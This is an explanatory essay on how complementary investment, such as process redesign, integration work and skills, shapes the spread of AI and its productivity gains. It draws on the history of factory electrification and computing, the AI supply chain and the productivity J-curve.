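# How complementary investment shapes the pace and character of AI deployment

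## What is complementary investment, and why might AI need it?

Complementary investment is money or effort spent on making a technology more valuable to its users. It covers redesigned processes, organised data, supporting software, training and new ways of dividing up work. Economists use the idea to explain why an invention can be on sale for years, at a falling price, before it raises output much. Organisations can buy a machine quickly, but making these other changes is slow. In recent years economists have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly general models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which one company trains and many others use for their own purposes.

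*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes an example from the consulting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells alongside its business programs. In 2025, KPMG applied the assistant to its own record of past software migrations, about 200,000 pages of internal documents plus material from earlier projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant but not its archive. KPMG's work was in deciding which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant.

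### General-purpose technologies

Complementary investment matters most for what economists call a general-purpose technology. *General-Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995), the standard account, gives such a technology three characteristics, with examples including the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. It is pervasive, meaning that a wide range of industries can use it. It has the potential to keep improving. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that each improvement makes users' own inventing, which economists call co-invention, more productive, so users develop new products and new ways of working.

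The last mark separates a general-purpose technology from an invention that is merely popular. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. The bulb spread to nearly every workplace and made each one somewhat more productive, but the growth stopped once the market was full. The dynamo let owners rearrange their factories, which brought further gains. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since demand for lighting also helped bring about central power stations.

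Improvements in a general-purpose technology make its users more inventive, and their inventions enlarge the market for further improvements. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, treats this feedback loop as the feature that distinguishes such technologies from other useful ones. The loop can be slow because the people who improve the technology and the people who use it make their decisions separately.

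Suppose an insurer is thinking of rebuilding its claims department around an AI model. The rebuilding would be more worthwhile with a better model, so the insurer has a reason to wait for one. The model's developer has a reason to wait too, because improving the model is expensive and pays off only if enough insurers, hospitals and banks have built something that uses it. The insurer also counts only its own savings, although its spending enlarges the market for better models, and the developer counts only the fees it can collect, although its improvements make every customer's redesign more valuable. Higher fees would not solve the problem, since an insurer that expects to hand over most of its gain will invest less. The insurer also has no reason to consider the hospitals that will later benefit from improvements its business helps pay for. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that, under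 ordinary market dealings, both sides are likely to innovate too little and too late.

AI developers have mostly not waited for users. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of irreversible spending on data centres and power generation, which it attributes partly to the expectation that millions of users will come. If one side is holding back the loop between developers' and users' investment, it is more likely to be the users.

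### What makes two things complements

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the return on the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on Japanese companies, put this in a form that also works for choices such as "redesign the department or don't", which do not come in smooth quantities. Write V(m, r) for the insurer's yearly profit, where m is 1 if it uses the model and 0 if not, and r is 1 if it redesigns its process and 0 if not. The model and the redesign are complements when

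V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) > V(1, 0) − V(0, 0).

The left side is what the model adds to a redesigned process. The right side is what it adds to the old one.

In the old process, a claims handler reads each letter or email, looks up the policy in one system, retypes the details into another, and sends anything above a small sum to a supervisor. The table gives invented figures for four ways to proceed from there.

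| What the insurer does | What happens to a claim | Yearly profit compared with today, after costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | It follows the old route | 0 |
| Model alone | Handlers get summaries and draft letters, but still retype the details, and the claim still waits for a supervisor | −1 |
| Redesigned process alone | Each claim has a single digital file and simple claims skip the supervisor, but staff must fill in every file by hand | −2 |
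| Both together | The model fills in the file, simple claims go straight to payment, and handlers work on the difficult ones | +5 |

Under the old process, the model loses the insurer $1 million a year. After the redesign, the same model adds $7 million a year by turning a $2 million loss into a $5 million gain. The redesign loses $2 million a year without the model and adds $6 million with it. Each therefore raises the return on the other by $8 million, and the two increases would be equal whatever the figures.

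When two changes improve performance only if made together, a careful manager who tried them one at a time would reject both. Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why companies outside Japan so often had poor results when they copied a single Japanese practice. They also thought it was a reason why reforms collapse halfway. Few organisations can change everything at once, so performance may get worse before the last change is in place, and someone may cancel the project before then.

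Complements can also be profitable on their own. If the model and the redesign each earned $1 million alone but earned $5 million together, they would still be complements, and the insurer could take one step at a time and profit from each. How often real firms can't do this is an empirical question. The table also simplifies by including only one new process, while a real insurer would have many partial changes to choose from. Milgrom and Roberts warn that leaving out an important alternative can spoil this kind of analysis.

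When models get cheaper, the insurer uses them more. Because models and redesign are complements, this makes redesign more worthwhile, which in turn makes the models more worthwhile. The total response to the lower price is therefore larger than it would be if the process stayed fixed. So cheaper or better models should lead to more spending on redesign, as long as the two remain complements. They might stop being complements if a model could handle the old forms and the retyping well, since redesign would then have less to add.

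### The AI supply chain

The insurer is at one end of what researchers call the AI supply chain, the network of organisations that contribute to developing and deploying AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible, and calls the recipient downstream. Chip makers and cloud companies are far upstream. Next comes the model developer, which trains a general model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds that model into a product or process for a particular use. A deployer uses the finished system in its own work.

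For the claims system, the model developer might be a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells access to its model. The integrator might be a firm that makes software for insurers. Its engineers connect the model to the policy records, write its instructions, test it on old claims and set the sum above which a person must approve a payment. This is integration work, the part of complementary investment that fits a model to one organisation's data, systems, rules and tasks. The insurer is the deployer. It trains its claims handlers, moves some of them to other jobs and answers complaints. If its own engineers had done the integration work, it would be both integrator and deployer.

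Organisations at the top of the supply chain also commonly have more than one role. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Starting from 36 model providers and searching public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, they found about 9,700 organisations with some link to the AI industry. The search misses private deals and is densest around the large model providers, so it probably undercounts downstream organisations, which do much of the integration.

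Sources name these roles differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the organisation that adapts a model to a use the "deployer" and the firm that works with the result the "user". The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions. There, a "deployer" is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, and a "provider" is one that develops a system or a general model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under those definitions, the claims-software firm would normally be a provider too, alongside the company that trained the model.

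When several organisations share the work, each has only part of the knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that users understand best what they will do with a system and what would follow if it failed, but may not know of weaknesses that somebody further up the chain has already found. For example, the model developer may know that its model sometimes misreads figures in scanned tables, while only the insurer knows that one such figure determines how much a flooded household receives.

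Control is split in the same way. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's maker trains it further on data from two unrelated hospitals. If the model's developer then updates the model, the app may break or behave unexpectedly, and its maker may be unable to undo the change without switching suppliers. Inside a single company, the teams could sort this out among themselves.

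### Access, use and deployment

Saying that a firm "has AI" can mean very different things. At the insurer, access means that handlers have a chatbot licence, whether or not anyone uses it. Use by individual workers means that some handlers draft their letters with the chatbot, but each claim follows the same route as before (the second row of the table). Deployment in a redesigned process means that the claim follows a different route (the last row).

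Surveys often fail to distinguish between these situations, and small changes in wording can change the results considerably. Castellacci cites a survey of American firms in which 7 per cent reported using AI to produce goods or services, while 17 per cent reported using it in any business function. Neither figure shows whether a firm has redesigned anything.

### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

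*AI and the Economy* (2026) states without qualification that AI satisfies all three conditions. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, says slightly more cautiously that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, "appears to exhibit" the three characteristics, though productivity gains may not be immediate.

Continued improvement is the easiest of the three to show. Baily and colleagues (2026) report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and that the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by about 24 per cent a year between 2007 and 2024. They cite the breadth of tasks AI can help with and its rising use across industries as evidence of pervasiveness, although use is much heavier in some industries, such as software, than in others. They also list many follow-on inventions, from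 chat interfaces to agents that write and test code on their own.

The argument is mostly about what ordinary firms would have to invent. Baily and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the necessary organisational change will take place. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, observed that the early commercial applications of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and argued that AI would need further innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many industries. His evidence showed adoption concentrated where complementary innovation was less necessary, such as in firms that had been digital from the start. Those early applications were largely search, advertising and recommendation systems, so his evidence bears less directly on the language models that firms now buy.

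Agrawal and colleagues note that AI might be a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, one aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all. The classification makes little difference to the insurer, because computing also needed complementary investment, and an AI that merely extends computing probably would too. It would matter more if AI turned out to be like the light bulb, which was easy to install and useful almost everywhere but offered little further growth once everyone had it.

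### Two questions about integration work

If every new use of AI needs a lot of integration work, AI will spread only as fast as organisations can do that work, however capable the models are. Measured productivity may even dip while they do it, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. Firms with money, engineers and orderly data will tend to go first and to start with the tasks that need the least reorganisation. But Agrawal and colleagues stress that benefits, as well as costs, differ between firms, so an insurer with very poor records may still move early if its claims department is expensive enough.

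Safety effort is work to prevent an AI system from causing harm, including safety training, testing, limits on access, monitoring and the response when something goes wrong. The more integration a use requires, the more safety decisions lie with integrators and deployers. At an insurer, these include which records the system can see, how much it may pay out without human approval, and who checks the claims it refuses. Much of the safety of such a use then depends on transferability, which is how far safety effort spent on the general model still protects people in a use that its developer never examined. If systems arrive nearly finished, the developer makes more of these decisions once, for all its customers. A developer can also do heavy integration work itself by placing its engineers inside the customer's organisation, so extensive integration does not always involve many organisations.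 Quick installation does not remove local risks. An insurer that connects a ready-made system in a week can still turn down valid claims, perhaps for months, if nobody there checks the refusals.

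## What delayed the gains from electricity and computing?

American factories began to drive machines with electric motors in about 1883, the year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power, but manufacturing productivity did not grow quickly until the 1920s. Businesses similarly bought computers for decades before economists could find much effect in national statistics. The economist Paul David made the comparison famous. In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) argued that the effect of computers on productivity should be judged over a long period, and a shorter version, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, followed in 1990. Forecasts that AI will raise productivity slowly often rest on these two cases. How far the cases support such forecasts depends on what caused the delays.

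### From line shaft to unit drive

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs this system from the papers and debates of engineers at the time. The engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected this line shaft to shorter shafts alongside it, and more belts connected those to the machines. Belts reached other storeys through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

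The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work, so labourers spent much of their time carrying half-finished goods back and forth. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

The first factory owners to use electricity on a large scale replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The power came over wires from a dam upriver, which was cheaper than burning coal at the mill. Most owners at this stage thought of electricity as a way to get power to the building.

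Group drive came next. From the early 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting across perhaps forty workshops. A manager could now stop one department while the others ran. Workshops could also face in any direction, and in 1897 a wheel maker in Connecticut built a factory with six wings, which would have been very awkward to drive from one central shaft. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the owner saved less than 1 per cent of total costs.

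Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up tons of shafting. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901, concluded that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These reports came from enthusiasts, some of whom sold electrical equipment, so they are better evidence of what a good conversion could achieve than of the average result.

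Unit drive usually cost more to install. A motor for a single machine has to handle that machine's heaviest load. The machines in a group rarely all reach their heaviest loads at once, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. An owner who compared only the cost of power might well have turned it down. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that electric drive would have been worth having even if it used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

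As in the insurance example, the two changes were complementary. Putting a motor on every machine brought little benefit while the machines stayed in their old rows, and owners could not rearrange them while belts supplied the power.

### When the gains came

Devine's figures show how electricity's share of factory power grew and how productivity changed over the same years. The last two columns are indexes (1879 = 100).

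| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent in the ten years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the ten years after. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years before it rose by half in a decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) estimates that total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs together, grew in American manufacturing by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth then slowed to just under 2 per cent a year up to 1937.

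The table shows that electric motors already supplied more than half of the power in 1919, yet productivity growth had hardly risen. Devine argues that this was because most of those motors were still turning shafts, and unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected full statistics on which drive system factories used, so Devine dated the change from arguments in engineering journals, textbook advice, machine tool design and the growth of power companies. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it hard to say in general whether group or unit drive was better. The match in timing between the spread of unit drive and the productivity surge of the 1920s is therefore plausible, but it rests partly on inference.

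David and Wright add evidence that the cause was common to most of manufacturing. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and improvements in the use of capital accompanied the electrification of power. They also stress that electricity did not act alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years before, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. Damron reports that earlier studies credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity between 1919 and 1929, which leaves at least half to other causes.

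### What held factories back

Many factory owners had steam engines and shafts that still worked, and they would have lost money by scrapping them. David and Wright regard this as the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Owners who added motors to the old equipment paid for both systems and kept the old layout. In the 1920s, when investment was high, firms built many new factories and could design them around unit drive from the start, often on a single storey. Some owners never converted, and one shoe factory in Maine was still running its machines from a line shaft in 1962.

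Power was also expensive or impossible to buy. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, which small firms could seldom afford to do. By 1919, power companies supplied 57 per cent. Over that decade, steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run, and alternating current allowed the companies to send power over long distances. David and Wright describe how power companies also largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to raise capital for regional networks. The price of electricity fell substantially in real terms from about 1914.

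Skills were scarce in two ways. Few manufacturers knew how to plan an electric factory, and buying motors was not enough to produce the gains. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing free engineering and installation. Its sales department, under Sarah Sheridan, was in effect doing customers' integration work in order to sell them electricity. On the factory floor, employers increasingly wanted people who could read, follow changing instructions and work reliably, because one mistake could hold up a fast-moving line. American high schools were turning out more such people by the 1920s. In Britain apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them, which David and Wright suggest is one reason its manufacturing productivity grew more slowly.

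Finally, suitable machines did not exist. Toolmakers had always built lathes and drills with pulleys for a belt. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their range for individual motors, but one engineer complained that machine tools needed "a complete re-design" for motors alone. In 1928, a textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. The toolmakers faced the waiting problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg later described, since a redesigned lathe would sell only if enough factories had electricity, and electricity was less useful to a factory with the old lathes.

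### Earlier gains in some places

Studies based on national totals can't separate these causes very well, because they were all changing at once. Two newer studies use more detailed records and reach different conclusions.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Sending electricity long distances was still expensive, so factories near a hydroelectric plant could get affordable power earlier. Industries also differed in how much power they needed, and some, such as flour milling and ice making, were already heavy users in 1890. If electricity raised productivity, heavy users' productivity should have grown more, relative to light users', in counties near hydropower than in counties far from it. This comparison cancels out anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a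 good river port, and anything that helped one industry everywhere.

Near hydroelectric plants, industries that used a lot of power soon pulled ahead of those that used little. Having a plant within 70 kilometres raised output per worker in the heavy users by about 4 per cent relative to the light users by 1900, and by about 11 per cent by 1920. In 1880, before electricity reached factories, there was no difference. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the country, the gains appeared only in 1930, much as in the older research. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power, and that the need to reorganise production mattered less than historians had thought.

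That conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support. Factories near hydropower did reorganise, and within about ten years they had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. The study therefore shows that reorganisation could be quick where power was cheap, not that it was unnecessary. The early gains also came when unit drive was still rare, so they leave room for larger ones later. An 11 per cent gap between two kinds of industry isn't directly comparable with a 72 per cent national rise, but the difference in size is large enough to take seriously.

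A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, shows how early a determined user could succeed with electricity. The river there was unsuitable for driving the mill directly. In 1893 General Electric proposed 17 alternating-current motors, mounted on the ceiling and each driving a group of machines. The owners accepted its bid, which was the most expensive. According to Fiszbein and colleagues, General Electric had to design the motors for the job, and they were at least six times as powerful as anything it had built before. The mill was using them by 1894, a quarter of a century before the national surge.

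Damron's study follows 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. By comparing each mill before and after it electrified, and with mills that had not, Damron found that electrification raised output per worker by 10 per cent and total factor productivity by 9 per cent. Since the two figures are so close, extra machinery and power can explain only a little of the gain in output per worker. The mills did not run more night shifts or, as far as the records show, make better cloth, so Damron infers that the rest of the gain came from rearranging the machines.

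The inference is reasonable, but it rests on ruling out other explanations, since the state's reports did not record how mills were laid out. Damron also found that mills running entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water, which fits the argument about layouts. But this comparison does not follow the same mills over time, so part of the difference may be that better managers were more likely to electrify fully.

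In the North Carolina records, mills with water power were slower to switch to electricity than mills with steam, probably because they had already paid for their dams and wheels. In other industries, factories were more likely to have electricity if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or were owned by corporations, mainly because corporations had more capital. Some factories gained early because they had cheap power and money to invest. The forty-year national delay therefore looks more like the time those conditions took to become common than like slow learning in every factory.

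### Computers and the Solow paradox

In the summer of 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.45 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. It also reports that growth in output per hour was still weak from 1988 to 1996, at 0.83 per cent a year.

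Economists offered several explanations for the delay in computing's gains. Statisticians may have missed some of the benefits. When an airline began to take telephone bookings around the clock, for example, its customers benefited, but the national accounts did not record any extra output. People may also have expected too much from a stock of machines that was still small. Computers and other office machines supplied under 2 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and only about 18 per cent in 1992. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware and software added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth around 1990. David accepted that this second explanation might be right but pointed out that it could not explain why productivity growth had collapsed. His preferred explanation was that the economy was in the middle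 of a long and costly reorganisation around computers, as it had once been around electricity.

David and Wright describe an unfinished reorganisation in offices, where firms bought personal computers and put them beside the mainframes, the large central machines that held their main records. Many of the new computers were used to imitate the simple terminals that had connected people to the mainframe. Staff produced smarter-looking documents and more reports, because these were the easiest improvements to make without changing anybody's job. Groups worked together in much the same way as before. David and Wright compare this to group drive, in which factory owners added electric motors without removing the shafts.

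They also suggest that the personal computer's flexibility contributed to the difficulty. Makers of dedicated word processors had sold machines for one job, such as producing contracts and insurance forms from stored text. Personal computers replaced these machines in the mid-1980s because they could do many jobs and run new software. But a general-purpose machine had to be adapted to each office, and that work moved to the customers.

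Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein named this work co-invention in *Technical Progress and Co-Invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996). They studied how large organisations in the early 1990s moved from mainframes to networks of smaller computers, which offered much cheaper computing. Organisations with complex systems were slow to leave their mainframes, although they spent the most on computing and seemed to have the most to save. According to Castellacci's summary of the findings, co-invention cost more for complex and unusual applications, and tools from the market could not reduce the cost much because the work depended on knowledge of the user's own processes. For instance, an insurer whose mainframe applied twenty years of policy rules would first have had to find out what all the rules were. In later work with Pai-Ling Yin, Bresnahan and Greenstein separated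 small adaptations from new uses and found that the new uses were rare but the most valuable.

If the need to adapt delayed the gains, computers should have been worth more in firms that had also changed how people worked. Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They combined records of computer spending at about 300 large American firms with surveys of how the firms organised work and how skilled their employees were. Firms with more computers tended to let teams and individual workers make more decisions, and to employ better-educated people. Computers also contributed more to output in firms that had made these changes. The study cannot rule out that well-run firms did everything better, because firms chose for themselves whether to buy computers and reorganise work.

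In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared growth in computer stock with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much as one would expect from their cost over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt interpreted this as a sign that firms spent those years on retraining and reorganisation, which was not counted as investment in the accounts. Errors in the data could account for part of the pattern, because they blur small yearly changes more than large changes over several years. Even so, a firm that judged a new system after twelve months would probably have underestimated it.

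The telephone industry changed even more slowly. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to replace the operators who connected calls by hand, who once made up more than half of its workforce. Mechanical switching existed in the late nineteenth century, but AT&T began to introduce it only in the late 1910s and then needed decades to finish. The operators' task was narrow and well understood, but nearly everything else in the company, from billing to the telephones in people's homes, was designed around having an operator on the line. Mechanical switching was also profitable only in large markets at first, so small towns waited longest. AT&T made its own equipment, so a stand-off between supplier and customer can't have been the main cause. This is only one company, and a regulated near-monopoly, but it shows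 that reorganisation can be slow even when the same company makes and uses the equipment.

American productivity growth eventually picked up, and by the end of the 1990s output per hour was growing by around 2 per cent a year. David was encouraged but thought it too early to be sure that computers were responsible. Others doubted that computers were as important as electricity. *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2000, reported the view that computers and the internet did not measure up to the great inventions of 1860 to 1900.

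### How far the comparison carries over to AI

*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) notes that AI has contributed modestly to productivity so far and that some people already speak of a new productivity paradox. Whether the explanations for the delayed gains from electricity and computing also apply to AI depends on which cause of delay is considered.

Of the causes of delay, the shortage of power has the weakest parallel in AI. A factory far from a transmission line in 1910 could not buy electricity. An insurer today can reach a capable model over its existing internet connection and pay by usage. Developers still have to build data centres, but each customer does not have to wait for a new connection.

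The dispute among historians therefore matters for AI. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that expensive or unavailable power was the main barrier, then AI doesn't face the biggest cause of electricity's delay, and its gains should arrive much sooner. If Devine and David are right that the large gains had to wait for new layouts, easy access will help less. The evidence is consistent with both explanations being partly right. Factories near hydropower gained quickly because they already used a lot of power and could use a cheaper supply immediately. The nearest equivalents in AI are uses where a firm already buys the same output in large amounts, such as translation, routine programming or answers to common customer questions. Uses that require a different process are more like unit drive.

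Old plant is a milder obstacle to AI than it was to electricity. An insurer can put a model on top of its existing systems within days, without knocking down a building. Similarly, Taftville added its first motor to existing equipment. But nothing forces the insurer to go further, and if the old claims system still works, replacing it may look like a waste of money. Organisations with complicated mainframes found that existing software can last a surprisingly long time.

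Of these causes of delay, the lack of suitable designs probably applies most to AI. Business software is designed for a person who reads a screen, fills in a form and passes it to another person for approval, much as old lathes were designed to be driven by a belt. AT&T's experience suggests that automating one step well can leave most of the work still to do if the neighbouring steps are designed for people. Unlike electric motors, however, AI models can write software and help to describe a process, so they may be able to do part of their own integration work.

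The skills constraint also applies to AI, although the scarce skill may be different. A firm can hire people who know about models, but it is harder to find someone who also knows why its own claims department does things in a certain order. The need for that second kind of knowledge made co-invention expensive in computing.

These precedents can't be used to date the gains from AI, because the length of the delay depends on when one starts counting. The surge of the 1920s came about 36 years after the first factory motors. The pick-up of the late 1990s came about 46 years after the first commercial computers, but only 16 years after the IBM personal computer. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same delays would put large gains from AI in about 2038, 2058 or 2068. Starting from the first commercial successes of deep learning in the early 2010s would make each date about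 ten years earlier.

Electrification also proceeded at different speeds in different countries. David and Wright report that Japan, which borrowed its electrical technology, had electrified its factories more completely than the United States by 1930, and that its productivity growth was much steadier, at 2.2 per cent a year before 1920 and 4.3 per cent in the following decade. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, then caught up with American levels of factory electrification within a few years. Some of the American delay may have been due to the First World War, which disrupted industrial investment. A forecaster who used only the American figures would wrongly attribute the effects of such events to electricity itself.

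Steam also shows that new layouts are not always the cause of delay. Devine points out that the switch from water to steam power involved no great change in how factories distributed power or arranged their machines. But Kishtainy reports the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first such a small part of the economy. The gains from computing came faster than those from steam, and Kishtainy thinks AI's may come faster still, though not necessarily on the scale that the most optimistic forecasts assume.

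The choice of examples is also biased, because economists remember steam, electricity and computing for the gains they eventually produced. David warned in 2000 that firms can spend years on ways of using a technology that turn out to be dead ends, and that nothing guarantees a positive result. David and Wright similarly thought that the history of electricity gave good reason not to be disappointed with computers too soon, but that it could not show that a surge must come or how fast computers would spread.

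## How do complements affect when firms adopt and when gains show?

A firm may delay adopting a technology because integration will be cheaper next year, or it may adopt early and then spend several years on reorganisation that statisticians do not count as investment. National productivity figures look disappointing in both cases, but only the reorganising firm has built anything that could raise its output later.

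### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models a firm that adopts a new technology and reorganises. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine, but only wages when its own staff spend a year redesigning a process. The redesigned process is intangible capital, a lasting asset without physical form. Statisticians leave it out of the firm's output while staff are creating it, and out of the firm's inputs once it is in use.

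Suppose a firm produces 100 a year. For three years it diverts 5 a year to building intangible capital, which returns 20 per cent a year and does not wear out. Its staff and equipment stay the same throughout.

| Year | Diverted to intangible capital | Return on capital already built | Counted output | Output including the new capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 96 | 101 |
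| 3 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 103 |

Counted output drops by 5 per cent in the first year and jumps by 6 per cent in the fourth. The firm's efficiency has not changed, because the extra output comes entirely from capital that it paid for. A statistician who cannot see that capital will attribute both changes to productivity, which will look 5 points too low in year 1 and 3 points too high from year 4. On a graph, the error dips below zero and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Most of the jump in year 4 comes from staff going back to ordinary work, and only 1 of the 6 points is a new return.

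In a whole economy some firms are always reorganising, so what matters is how fast this uncounted investment is growing. Ordinary growth accounting takes the growth of output, subtracts the part that growth in labour and capital can explain, and calls the remainder growth in total factor productivity. Leaving uncounted investment out of output makes the remainder too small. Leaving the resulting capital out of inputs makes it too large. For one kind of recorded investment, such as software, the net error is

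true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K).

Here z is the price of a unit of software and λ is what the unit is worth to the firm once it is installed and working. So λ/z − 1 is the value of the uncounted assets that come with each dollar of software. I is the number of units bought and Y is total output, so zI/Y is software spending as a share of output. The last bracket is the growth rate of software investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. The full equation adds up these terms for every kind of investment.

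In a hypothetical example, each dollar of software comes with two dollars of uncounted training and redesign. Software spending is 2 per cent of output and grows by 15 per cent a year, while the capital stock grows by 3 per cent. Measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.12, or about half a percentage point a year, where 0.12 is the gap between the two growth rates. If software spending later stops growing at 4 per cent of output while capital still grows by 3 per cent, measured growth is too high by about a quarter of a point. The error in growth disappears when investment and capital grow at the same rate, even though firms are still reorganising.

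Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. American output grew by 2.17 per cent a year from 2010 to 2017, down from 2.72 per cent from 2000 to 2007, a difference of about $107 billion in output in 2017. They put corporate investment in AI at $26–39 billion in 2016, so uncounted investment would have had to be roughly three or four times that amount to fill the gap. They thought that ratio was possible, but that AI spending in earlier years was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

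Even for 2017, the calculation seems to overstate how much uncounted investment lowered growth. A constant amount of uncounted investment does not lower growth. In years 2 and 3 of the table, the firm still diverts 5, but its counted output rises. To keep growth half a point lower, uncounted investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year.

### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

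Nobody records the intangible capital directly, so economists estimate it from stock-market values. If investors price a company correctly, its market value includes the value of its trained staff and redesigned processes as well as its buildings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the market values of listed American companies with their recorded assets. If an extra dollar of a recorded asset goes with three extra dollars of market value, they infer that the company also has two dollars of unrecorded assets. In the 2018 version, a dollar of ordinary assets went with about one dollar of market value, while a dollar of research and development went with between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on what else they controlled for.

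The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), estimates that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017, after adjusting for intangible capital related to computer hardware and software. The gap is in the level of productivity, not its yearly growth, and mostly concerns computing before the present wave of AI. The estimate also implies that the economy was still in the low part of the curve in 2017, with much of the return on its software still to come.

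The estimate depends heavily on share prices accurately reflecting the value of companies' capital. A company with few competitors can have a high market value because it charges high prices, and the method would count part of that value as intangible capital. The model avoids this problem only by assuming that firms are competitive. If investors became too optimistic about technology companies, the estimated capital would grow even if those companies had not invested more in training. The ratios are also imprecise. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that a dollar of computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, but the margin of error ran from roughly $4 to $20.

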